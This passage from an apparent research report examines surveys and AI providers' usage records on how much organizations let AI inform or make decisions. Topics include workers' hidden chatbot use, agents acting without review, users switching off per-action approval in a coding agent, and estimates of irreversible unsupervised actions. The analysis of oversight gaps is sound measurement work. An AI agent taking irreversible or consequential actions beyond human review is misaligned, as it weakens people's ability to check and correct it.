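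Benaich, an AI investor, also cites a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one function. Of the 1,719 respondents, 36% worked at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, which are a tiny fraction of all firms.

Official and executive surveys disagree outside the United States too. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The study shares authors and data with the Atlanta Fed's survey, so its figure isn't independent evidence on the American gap. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours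 a week.

### How deep the use goes

Between November 17, 2025 and February 8, 2026, the Census Bureau also asked how firms used AI. About 117,000 businesses responded, making this by far the largest source on how deeply firms have integrated AI, but the response rate was only around 10%. The Bureau adjusts for differences in response by state, sector and firm size. This doesn't correct for any difference in willingness to respond between AI users and non-users within the same state, sector and size class.

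Differences in response rates could cause a large error. If AI users were twice as likely to respond as other firms, an observed rate of 18% would correspond to a true rate of about 10%. If they were half as likely, the true rate would be about 31%. Both ratios are invented, and nothing suggests that the real difference is so big. But a large sample wouldn't correct such a bias, and the Bureau's published margins of error don't include it.

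Most adopters (57%) used AI in only one to three of the 15 business functions on the Bureau's list, according to a poster by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) that accompanies the working paper. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and the least common were distribution, production and sourcing. A factory or wholesaler can't suspend those last three for long, so the pattern suggests that few firms would have had to close if their AI had failed for a month.

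The survey shows where firms use AI but gives little evidence of how much it influences their decisions there. The 45% for strategy could include both a firm whose manager asked a chatbot to summarize what competitors charge and one whose manager adopted a chatbot's plan for a new branch without reading it closely.

Workers used generative AI for similarly modest tasks. Among firms whose workers used it, 85% reported use for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analyzing documents. About 65% reported three such tasks or fewer. Some workers used AI at firms that had not formally adopted it.

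The Bureau also asked whether AI helped people do tasks (augmentation) or did the tasks in their place (substitution). Two-thirds of adopters (66%) used it only for augmentation. *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, a Census presentation by Jarmin, puts the share of firms that used AI to replace workers' tasks at about one in four. This must mean one in four adopters, because fewer than a quarter of all firms used AI at the time. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number.

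Together, these figures give a rough estimate for the whole economy. If 18% of firms used AI, a quarter of those replaced tasks, and at most 29% of that group replaced more than a small number, then about 1.3% of American firms had handed over more than a few tasks:

0.18 × 0.25 × 0.29 ≈ 0.013

The share would probably be higher if weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. It has probably risen since the winter, because adoption has grown and the models have become much better at long tasks. But replacing a task doesn't always mean handing over a decision. Software that copies invoice totals into a ledger replaces a clerk's task without changing who decides whom to pay. So in early 2026, most American firms were far below the level of substitution in the gradual-failure stories.

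### What managers say agents may do

Consultancies and business publishers have asked managers how much an AI system may do without a person's approval, which census questions don't cover. The answers range from "most" to "none".

The professional-services firm EY and the research company Oxford Economics surveyed senior business and government leaders about agents. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) gives the results, published on December 3. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) reports a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat about agents that change live software. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) covers large American companies that trade in or build physical goods. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes an international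 survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne.

| Survey | Who answered | What managers reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY and Oxford Economics | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | Agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | 140 readers and panel members who chose to take part | Agents may make some production changes without human review, or will be able to within a year | 56% of those with autonomous agents |
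| PYMNTS, May 2026 | 60 technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue | Company fully allows autonomous AI action | 0% |
| Vanson Bourne | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue | AI acts within set rules without routine review, or finishes whole processes without approval | 54–59%, depending on the type of AI |

EY's 41% is the most striking result because it concerns material decisions. Only 21% of the same leaders said that agents could start a payment or other financial transaction, and 19% said that agents could sign contracts and carry them out. So in at least 20% of organizations, leaders said that agents made or approved material decisions but didn't say that agents could start a financial transaction. "Material" could mean different things to different respondents, and "make or approve" covers both an agent that chooses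 a supplier and one that checks whether an expense claim follows the rules.

The sample also leans heavily toward organizations that already use agents. Nearly all of them must have had agents, because 99% had seen at least one agent problem or near miss that required intervention in the previous 12 months. Only about a quarter of American firms use AI of any kind. The 41% therefore describes organizations far ahead of the typical firm and can't be applied to the whole economy.

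EY sells advice on managing technology and risk, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The headline finding of its release, *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), favors controls that clients might hire it to design. EY uses the term "agentic chain of control" for monitoring, detection and recovery that cover most or all agents. Only 6% of organizations, or roughly 105 respondents, had these controls. Of this group, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others.

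This difference doesn't prove that controls cause delegation, because enthusiastic organizations may adopt both. Most organizations in the survey had weaker protection. About 65% could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, and the rest couldn't or didn't know.

#### The fall at VentureBeat

VentureBeat asked whether organizations let agents deploy code or system changes to production (the live systems that customers and staff use) with automated tests as the only check. In July, 75% of respondents with autonomous agents said their organizations already allowed this for certain changes or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August, 56% said so. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

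The headline describes this as a fall in the share of enterprises "trusting AI agents to make production changes on their own". But in August only 32% already allowed such changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes, while the other 24% were still working toward allowing them. The fall could therefore be mostly companies dropping their plans, and it doesn't show that any company withdrew permission it had already given.

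VentureBeat surveyed a separate group of volunteers each month, and the August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases (53%, up from 44%). Plumb looks only at those buyers and finds an even larger fall, from 88% to 61%. The change in job roles is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but the two groups could differ in other ways, such as industry or experience with agents.

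The August percentages also come from only about 118 organizations with agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. Still, some caution about agents would be understandable, since 61% of organizations that test them before deployment had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass its tests and then cause a failure that affected customers.

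#### Why one survey finds most and another finds none

PYMNTS's results appear to directly contradict those of the other surveys. Every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents retrieve information but not act on it. Only 5% of retailers let agents act, and then only with human approval. The survey covered just 60 executives, and the percentages suggest about 20 in each industry, which would make the 5% a single retailer.

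The same wholesalers used AI in 35 of the 75 tasks that PYMNTS tracked, including writing contracts and detecting security threats. They were the most advanced adopters in the group but among the strictest about letting agents act, so the number of tasks was a poor guide to how much they delegated to agents.

In Vanson Bourne's survey, by contrast, more than half of managers said their teams' AI could act without routine review or complete processes without approval. The share was 59% for conversational AI and virtual agents, 54% for standalone generative tools, and 56% for robotic process automation, which is software that follows a fixed script, for example to copy data from one form to another. Such scripts have run unattended for years. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours would also qualify, so managers could answer "yes" about AI with almost no power over anything important.

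Another poll shows how much the results depend on the question asked. EY surveyed 202 senior AI decision-makers at American public companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, the same threshold that PYMNTS used. Of those whose companies used agents, 85% said that some of their systems worked without real-time human involvement. This figure and PYMNTS's 0% could both be accurate, even if the polls had covered the same companies, because an agent limited to look-up can also work without real-time involvement, for example by searching a company's files overnight and leaving a summary for the morning.

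Differences between industries probably matter too. Vanson Bourne's respondents included banks and healthcare companies, while PYMNTS covered wholesale, retail and construction. Agents have become more capable since the PYMNTS survey in May, but timing is unlikely to explain a difference between none and most, especially if VentureBeat is right that some companies became more cautious over the summer.

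### Permission and the share of decisions

None of these surveys gives the proportion of decisions that agents make. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 organizations each make 1,000 material decisions a year, and that 41 of them let agents make or approve some. EY would report 41% whether agents made or approved ten decisions at each of the 41 organizations, which is 0.4% of all decisions, or 500 at each, which is 20.5%.

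The share could also grow fiftyfold, from the first case to the second, without changing the survey result. The result could instead rise from 41% to 80% because many more organizations let an agent approve small refunds. Annual surveys of permission may therefore miss the growth that matters most to the gradual-failure stories and exaggerate growth that matters little.

If organizations all made similar numbers of decisions, the 41% would be a rough upper limit on the formal authority given to agents, but their real authority could exceed it. Managers in an organization that forbids agents to decide may still approve AI recommendations without forming a view of their own. The loan officer who thinks independently about one file in ten would truthfully report that a human makes every decision.

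Part of the difficulty is that the surveys ask about whole organizations. In *From the firm- to the application-level*, Castellacci (2026) argues that researchers should instead study individual AI applications, since one firm can have many with different purposes and technologies. He is mainly interested in innovation, but his argument also applies to authority. A bank might have one agent that sorts mail unsupervised and another that may only summarize mortgage files, and a single answer for the bank would misdescribe at least one of them.

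A better survey would ask how many cases each application handled last month, how many it settled without human review, how many results staff changed, and how serious a mistake would be. The Bank of England's 2024 survey came closer by counting uses of AI as well as firms, but it gave every use the same weight. Managers might also struggle to answer such detailed questions. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 37% said AI had made it unclear who owned a decision.

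## Chatbot use that employers have not approved

Workers' use of AI tools for their jobs without their employer's approval or knowledge is often called shadow AI. It requires no budget or contract, since anyone with a browser can paste a document into a free chatbot. Managers can report only the AI use they know about, so their reports may leave out some shadow AI.

Suppose a purchasing analyst at a furniture maker has to recommend which of three foam suppliers to drop. She pastes their quotes and a year of delivery records into a chatbot, using her own free account. The chatbot recommends dropping the supplier with the most late deliveries. She tidies the wording, puts the analysis into the company's template and sends it to her manager under her own name. He reads it, finds it sensible and cancels the contract. Most of the late deliveries happened in one month, when a flood closed a road,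 but the records didn't include reasons for the delays and nobody asked about them.

AI shaped this decision although the company never decided to use it. Most records of the decision would leave out the AI's part:

| Record | What it would contain | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Contract file | The memo and the manager's approval | The chatbot |
| Software spending | Nothing, because the account is free | The chatbot |
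| Company network log | At most, a visit to the chatbot's website | The use she made of the answer, and the whole visit if she used her phone |
| Chatbot provider's records | The conversation | The canceled contract |
| Survey of firms | "No", if whoever answers doesn't know | Her use of AI |
| Survey of workers | Her use of AI for analysis | The memo and the contract |

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that the provider would usually not know her occupation either. In their survey of American workers, AI use was highest in management and professional jobs, and in tasks such as analyzing data, interpreting information and writing, which go into a memo like this one. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a review of unapproved AI in critical infrastructure, also lists operational decision support among the reported uses.

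### Firms' use and workers' use in the Census survey

The Census Bureau's supplementary questions in the winter of 2025–26 provide the largest comparison of firms' and workers' AI use. Bonney and colleagues report that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. Weighted by employment, the figures were 32% and 41%.

One person answered both questions on the firm's behalf, so the gap of five percentage points is not a reliable measure of hidden use. If nobody had told that person about the furniture analyst's chatbot, her use would appear in neither figure. According to a summary of the paper by the AI company TinyFish, the questions also covered different periods, the previous two weeks for firms and six months for workers. A firm whose bookkeeper last used a chatbot two months earlier could truthfully answer "no" to the first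 and "yes" to the second.

TinyFish also reports that 14.4% of firms had both kinds of use, 6.8% had only workers' use, and 2.5% had only firms' use. The last group might include firms whose AI runs inside automated processes that no employee operates. The three groups total 23.7%, so counting all the informal use that respondents knew about would raise the Census Bureau's adoption rate by only about six points. The survey can't measure use that respondents didn't know about.

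### No policy, a broken policy, a personal account or a secret

Reports on shadow AI often combine four situations that can occur separately: using AI where the employer has no policy, breaking a policy, using a personal account, and hiding the use from a manager. For example, if the furniture maker has no rules on AI, the analyst did not break an AI policy. She could also have kept the chatbot's part in the memo from her manager even if the company had given her an approved account.

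The best-known international figures on all four come from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). The study surveyed more than 48,000 people, including more than 32,000 workers, in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

#### Use without a policy

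In the Melbourne study, only about two in five employees said their organization had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five didn't know whether it did. Among those who used AI at work, 56% had at some time done so without knowing whether it was allowed. A firm without a policy may not object to employees using AI, so these figures reflect uncertainty about the rules more than disobedience.

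#### Use against a policy

In the same study, 44% of AI users said they had used AI in ways that broke policies or guidelines, including 13% who had done so only "rarely". The 44% can also include people whose employers welcomed AI but didn't want them to upload customer data, for example. Only 6% of employees said their organization banned generative AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, give a much lower estimate of outright defiance. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, such as law, accounting and teaching. Employers encouraged chatbots for 43% of the workers, allowed them for 21% and prohibited them for about 6%. Where employers prohibited chatbots, use was roughly a third of the baseline rate. If that baseline is the 47% of workers who used chatbots without encouragement,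 about 16% of workers under a ban used them anyway. That would be about 1% of all the workers surveyed:

0.06 × 0.16 ≈ 0.01

The true share could be higher than 1%. Statistics Denmark invited workers through their official digital mailboxes and linked their answers to administrative records, which may have made some reluctant to admit breaking a rule, while the Melbourne survey was anonymous. But most of the difference between 1% and 44% probably comes from the questions, because defying a ban is only one of many ways to break a policy.

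The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that bans on generative AI may be ineffective, because 67% of AI users whose employers banned it had used AI inappropriately, such as by uploading company information to public tools, compared with 33% of those whose employers had no policy. These percentages leave out workers who obeyed the ban by not using AI, so a ban could reduce the number of people misusing AI even if the rate is higher among those who still use it. Suppose that 60 of 100 workers use AI when there is no policy, and that a ban reduces this to 20, in line with the Danish finding. The number misusing AI would then fall from 20 (a third of 60) to about 13 (two-thirds of 20).

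#### Personal accounts

In the Melbourne study, 70% of AI users used free public tools for work, 42% used tools from their employer, and 18% paid for public tools themselves. Respondents could choose more than one answer. The survey counted voice assistants such as Siri as AI tools, so the 70% doesn't refer only to chatbots. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which found that 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work.

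Employers have since become more involved. For *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries in January and February 2026, asking whether their employers encouraged AI use, provided tools or offered training. In the United States, 44% of employees received none of these. Across the seven countries, about 10% of workers without this support used AI, after adjustment for occupation, industry and other differences. If that rate held in the United States, about 4% of American employees would be using AI without employer support, compared with the 43% of workers who used it at all. Roughly nine in ten American users would therefore have had some support from their employer, though they might still have preferred their own accounts for some tasks.

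#### Concealment from a manager

In the Melbourne study, 61% of AI users had avoided revealing that they had used AI in their work, and 55% had presented AI-generated content as their own. The figures fall to 42% and 39% when people who did these things only rarely are excluded.

Colleagues' judgments could discourage workers from disclosing that they use a chatbot, even when their company pays for it. Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, ran an experiment in which 961 American knowledge workers judged identical pieces of writing. They rated the writer as lazier, less principled and less worthy of recommendation when told that AI had helped.

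Employees who don't mention using AI are not necessarily deceiving their managers. The advisory firm EisnerAmper (2025) surveyed American desk workers with degrees who had used AI for work in the past year. It found that 41% told their manager or asked permission before using it, while 84% of managers acknowledged that their teams used AI to some extent. A manager can therefore know that the team uses chatbots without knowing that one of them wrote a particular memo. Some managers may prefer not to know. In interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) found secret AI use at companies that prohibited it. One participant, who sometimes supervised other employees, had "turned a blind eye" when AI seemed to improve the work.

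### Newer surveys by software companies

The payroll and hiring company Employment Hero surveyed 5,454 workers and 3,290 business leaders in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand in April and May 2026 (*Almost Half Gen Z Workers Are Hiding Their AI Use*, 2026). A third of employees deliberately hid their use of AI tools from management, Smith (2026) reports in a trade magazine. This is about half of Melbourne's 61%, but the difference doesn't show that concealment has declined. Melbourne asked AI users whether they had ever avoided revealing their use, for any reason, while Employment Hero's figure covers only deliberate hiding from management, and in only four countries.

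Two other results from 2026 are higher. A survey by the office-technology company Ricoh found that half of workers used unapproved tools every month (Hale, *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, 2026). The software company PagerDuty found that two-thirds of office workers secretly used banned AI tools (Udinmwen, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, 2026). If only about 6% of staff work under a general ban, as the Danish and Melbourne studies suggest, "banned" here must mostly mean particular tools the company hasn't approved. PagerDuty's sample was also narrow. In Australia it was 250 office professionals outside IT, all at companies with at least $500 million in revenue (Technology Decisions, *Majority of office workers use AI at work despite policies*, 2026).

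Companies' own monitoring could avoid the weaknesses of self-reports, but few workers seem to be monitored. Only 22% of the AI users in the EisnerAmper survey said their employer actively monitored their AI use. *Detecting Shadow AI* provides an openly available program for finding unapproved agents on company computers and evaluates it in a controlled test. Such a test can measure how reliably the program recognizes an agent, but not how many employees run one. No comparable public count of unapproved accounts exists for a representative group of employers.

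### Whether hidden use makes official figures too low

If many workers hide their AI use, the official adoption rates may be too low. In the Federal Reserve note, Allen accepts that surveys from 2023 and 2024 found substantial use without managers' knowledge or approval. But he doubts that hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives themselves now report high adoption rates. Hidden use could explain the gap between the executives' 78% and the much lower Census figure only if executives knew about it and the people filling in the Census form didn't.

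The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) considers whether workers are using AI without their employers knowing, and concludes that the gap between worker and firm surveys came mostly from the wording of the old Census question. It estimates from the pattern in Europe that 34% of American firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025. The reworded Census question still found only about 17% late that year, half the estimate. The article suggests that a more detailed list of technologies would have led more firms to answer "yes".

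Bick and colleagues found that the share of workers using AI was on average only four percentage points higher than the share of firms using it, in the European countries where they could compare the two. This small gap is only limited evidence against hidden use, because the surveys don't match workers to their own employers. Both rates could be 30% even if many of the workers who used AI had employers that reported none.

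Allen is probably right about adoption rates, because hidden use doesn't change the answer of a firm that already counts as an adopter. But hidden use can make AI's role within firms look smaller than it is. Most adopters tell the Census Bureau that they use AI in three or fewer business functions, and they can't include functions where staff use it secretly. Surveys that ask workers directly avoid this problem if the workers answer honestly.

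### Real authority in a memo nobody knows is AI-written

The furniture company's manager has formal authority over the contract, and he thinks he is relying on his analyst's judgment. Suppose that he forms his own view of 30% of the memos he receives, and that she forms her own view of 20% of those she prepares with the chatbot. If their checks are independent and they otherwise accept what they are given, the chatbot has real authority in 56% of the decisions:

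(1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.56

Now suppose the manager would study 60% of the analyst's memos if he knew how she wrote them. The chatbot's share would fall to 32%. Hiding chatbot use can therefore shift authority to AI even if the model and the analyst behave as before. All these percentages are invented, and disclosure might have the opposite effect if the manager trusted chatbots more than his staff. Atlassian's experiment doesn't settle this, because it measured what people thought of the writer, not how carefully they checked the work.

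The analyst may also have more control than the example implies. She chooses what to paste in, and she can reject the answer or use the chatbot only to write up a conclusion she has already reached. In the Melbourne study, 66% of AI users had relied on AI output without evaluating it at least once, and 42% did so sometimes or more often. These figures don't distinguish decisions such as choosing a supplier from minor tasks such as checking a spelling.

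A chatbot in a browser can only inform or recommend, the lowest two steps of authority in the loan example. Unapproved agents could go further if workers gave them access to company email or files. But even a chatbot that only writes memos can create dependence. If a company's leaders don't know which analyses rely on AI, they may wrongly believe that the staff could manage without it for a month. They also can't take back tasks that they don't know staff have handed over. The gradual-failure stories mostly describe organizations that delegate because of competition, but workers can be under similar pressure. Almost half of AI users in the Melbourne study worried about being left behind if they didn't use it.

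None of these surveys examines how AI output affected particular decisions. To do that, researchers would have to start with a sample of decisions, such as canceled contracts or rejected job applicants, and obtain the memos, earlier drafts and chat histories behind them. They would also need to find out whether the manager would have chosen differently if the chatbot had recommended something else. The study would most need workers who hide their AI use, but they would probably be the hardest to recruit because they have little reason to hand over their chat histories.

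## What AI companies' usage records show

AI providers hold the chat histories needed to study how far organizations have handed work and decisions to language models. But customers' messages are private, so the companies' researchers generally don't read them. Instead, a language model sorts the messages into categories, and the researchers publish only totals and averages.

In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method to study Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can draw on a company's files, emails and meeting transcripts. Their software picked one prompt at random from each conversation and gave it to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, along with three other prompts for context. The model assigned the chosen prompt to a broad category and then a narrower one. The Economic Index is Anthropic's series of reports on how people use its model Claude.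 For these reports, Anthropic (2026) has Claude itself answer set questions about anonymized transcripts, including how much autonomy the user gave it.

### Writing and looking things up

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies ChatGPT Enterprise, the centrally managed version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to organizations. Its sample of workers' use covers 1,764 organizations and 17.4 million messages, measured six months after each organization adopted the product.

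Across all customers, output measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and generate) grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organizations that had adopted by June 2025, it grew about fourfold. If total output in June is set at 1, the March total was 7, with about 4 from these older customers and about 3 from newer ones. About half of the growth therefore came from organizations that a survey would already have counted as adopters in June.

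Most of this use was writing, communication and summarizing information. More than half of weekly users asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half used it for technical work such as coding. During the study period, the output came overwhelmingly from ChatGPT and other tools that don't act as agents. In terms of the loan example, the AI mostly informed and recommended.

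Executives, founders and partners made up 9% of weekly users at the average firm, but they sent fewer messages than their colleagues. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages per week than the average user at the same firm. Message counts are a poor guide to influence, however, because one question from a chief executive about closing a factory could matter more than forty messages from a trainee drafting emails.

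Microsoft's records look similar. In one week of February 2026, almost 60% of prompts to Copilot were requests for information or for edits to existing text. Counts and colleagues also classified 105,000 conversations using the US Department of Labor's list of work activities, separating the user's goal from what Copilot did. "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" was among the most common user goals, while Copilot mainly gave advice, explanations and information. This suggests that people often consult Copilot about decisions, but it doesn't show how often they follow its advice. The category is also broad enough to include fixing a spreadsheet.

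Many kinds of work hardly appear in the Copilot data. These missing activities make up an estimated 37% of the work in banking, including negotiating contracts, and 57% in manufacturing. Some may be rare rather than absent, since the researchers dropped any activity below 0.05% of the total, and a bank might use other AI software for some of this work. Still, a chat assistant with such gaps is far from replacing most labor and thought, which Kulveit's story requires.

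### The move to agents in 2026

The finding that organizations' use was overwhelmingly non-agentic was probably out of date by the time OpenAI published it in August. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used records up to June 11 to show that the number of weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, had grown more than fivefold since January.

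| | Individual accounts | Organizational accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran two or more agents at once during the week | 36% | 33% | 89% |

In organizations, then, about one user in six generated most of the output. The average Codex user generated between eight and ten times as much text with Codex as the average ChatGPT user did with ChatGPT, depending on how many people used both. Measuring agent use by share of staff therefore gives a much lower figure than measuring it by share of AI output.

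Neither number measures the share of work that agents do. Agents generate a lot of intermediate text that nobody needs to read. Some Codex use is also ordinary conversation, and only 60% of Codex turns used an external tool, compared with 22% of ChatGPT turns.

The tasks have become longer too. Among a small sample of individual users, the share who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated these durations from the prompts. Most of these users' requests could still have been short, and the figures don't show whether Codex succeeded.

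OpenAI's staff are far from typical because they have no usage limits, know the models well, and received company training in Codex. But their records show how quickly a department can change. In January, OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams barely used Codex. By early April it generated about 20% of their AI output, and within another month about 75%. Projections based on the steady growth in the Census survey could miss jumps like this. However, more delegated work doesn't necessarily mean more delegated decisions, since a lawyer who has an agent compare two contracts may still decide which one to sign.

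*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August, agents working interactively with employees ran for six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Instead, they have started building tools to monitor the agents. Their position is similar to that of the overloaded boss described by Aghion and Tirole.

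### A million tool calls

None of these records shows how often a person supervises an agent. The most direct evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message) from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Claude then judged each call from its context, including the instructions and the conversation so far.

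About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

Claude also scored actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades took place, and it believes that many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

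Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Anthropic suggests that approving each action becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may also bring harder tasks. The drop is less worrying because complex tasks are not necessarily high-stakes. A one-line change to a payment system could do more harm than writing a compiler.

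All these percentages for human involvement are probably too high, and Anthropic treats them as upper bounds. When it checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a transcript as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript can contain a customer's complaint because an unsupervised agent is sorting complaints.

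But Anthropic also can't see reviews that happen outside the transcript. If a bank's agent writes refusal letters and puts them in a queue for an officer to read before they go out, Anthropic would see an agent working alone. This error makes human involvement look too low, so the 73% is an upper bound only on the supervision that Claude could have detected.

### Less approval and more interruption

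Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. New users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

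This is plausible, but averages can't establish it, because the people who approve automatically may not be the people who interrupt. Suppose 40% of experienced users approve everything automatically and never interrupt, while the other 60% approve each step and interrupt in 15% of turns. If both groups have equally many turns per person, the average interruption rate is 9%:

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 15 = 9

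Both published figures would then be correct even though nobody who had stopped approving each action was watching. The percentages in this example are invented, but Anthropic could rule the case out by reporting how often people interrupt sessions in which actions are approved automatically. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it cites the pattern as a reason not to require human approval of every action, and such a rule would slow its product.

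People may intervene less because the model's work has improved and needs less correction, not because their oversight has weakened. Among Anthropic's employees, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). The user makes that choice, but from a list that Claude wrote. Only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting.

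The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The increase was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, delegation could keep rising for some time even without better models.

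### Discretion without high stakes

In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Calculations and translations scored lowest, and websites, games and presentations scored highest. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than ordinary chat and Cowork, an Anthropic agent for a wider range of users.

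About two-thirds of this difference came from people delegating more of the work within the same kind of task. The median session that produced a blog post had 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. A gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models. How much people delegate therefore seems to depend on the product as well as the model, and a company could change how much its employees delegate by giving them different software.

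The scale is easy to misread as a measure of authority. Building a website involves hundreds of choices about layout and wording, and almost all of them are trivial and easy to change. Refusing a loan is a choice between yes and no. An agent that refused loans under a strict rule could score low on discretion while making decisions that ruined businesses. (The choices that people and Claude make in coding sessions are the subject of Anthropic's separate analysis of about 400,000 of them.)

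The June data also include a lot of activity outside organizations. Personal use made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends.

### One decision among forty tool calls

Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls while processing the bakery's loan application. A loan officer supervises the first 30, in which the agent collects bank statements and summarizes the accounts. She then goes home, and in the last ten calls the agent scores the application, refuses the loan and emails the bakery. A person was in the loop for 75% of the calls, close to Anthropic's 73%, but the agent made the only consequential decision, to refuse the loan, without supervision.

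At another bank, the agent makes the first 39 calls unsupervised. An officer then reads the file, forms her own view and tells the agent to send the refusal. She is involved in 2.5% of the calls but has real authority over the decision.

So the percentage of supervised calls could be high or low under almost any division of authority between people and AI. Work with many small steps also dominates the averages, because the sample is drawn from individual calls. A coding agent that edits a file 500 times is 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as an agent that cancels one supplier's contract. To estimate AI's share of decisions, researchers would have to group the calls by case and find the call that settled each one, but Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions.

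### How many acts a rate of 0.8% can mean

Most people would find it reassuring that only 0.8% of actions are irreversible. But suppose a provider's customers make 100 million tool calls a day, an invented number. Then 800,000 irreversible actions happen every day:

100,000,000 × 0.008 = 800,000

That is 292 million irreversible actions a year. If a person was involved in 73% of them, the same share as in the whole sample, 216,000 a day would happen without one. Customers may well supervise irreversible actions more closely than other actions, but even if a person was involved in 95% of them, 40,000 a day would still happen without one.

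The number of irreversible acts could also rise while their rate falls. If daily calls grew tenfold and the irreversible share halved to 0.4%, the total would reach four million a day, five times the earlier number. Anthropic published only the rate, although the number matters more for judging accumulated harm.

Many of these acts would be unimportant. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which nobody can unsend but which may only confirm an appointment. The category would also exclude serious decisions that are only partly reversible, such as refusing the bakery's loan.

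Small percentages are particularly sensitive to labeling errors. Suppose only 0.4% of actions are really irreversible, and the classifier catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the reversible ones. It would report about 0.8%, twice the true rate:

0.004 × 0.8 + 0.996 × 0.005 ≈ 0.008

In another invented example, if the true rate were 1.2% and the classifier missed a third of the cases but raised no false alarms, it would also report 0.8%. Anthropic compared Claude's labels with internal data where it could, but its staff could not inspect the customers' data directly because of privacy rules.

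Simple labels are easier to trust. Johnston and colleagues checked their classifier against the job titles of a small group of employees and found that it had labeled more than 90% of the engineers as developers. Whether an action is reversible is harder to judge, because it can depend on a customer's backups or contracts, which the model may not have access to.

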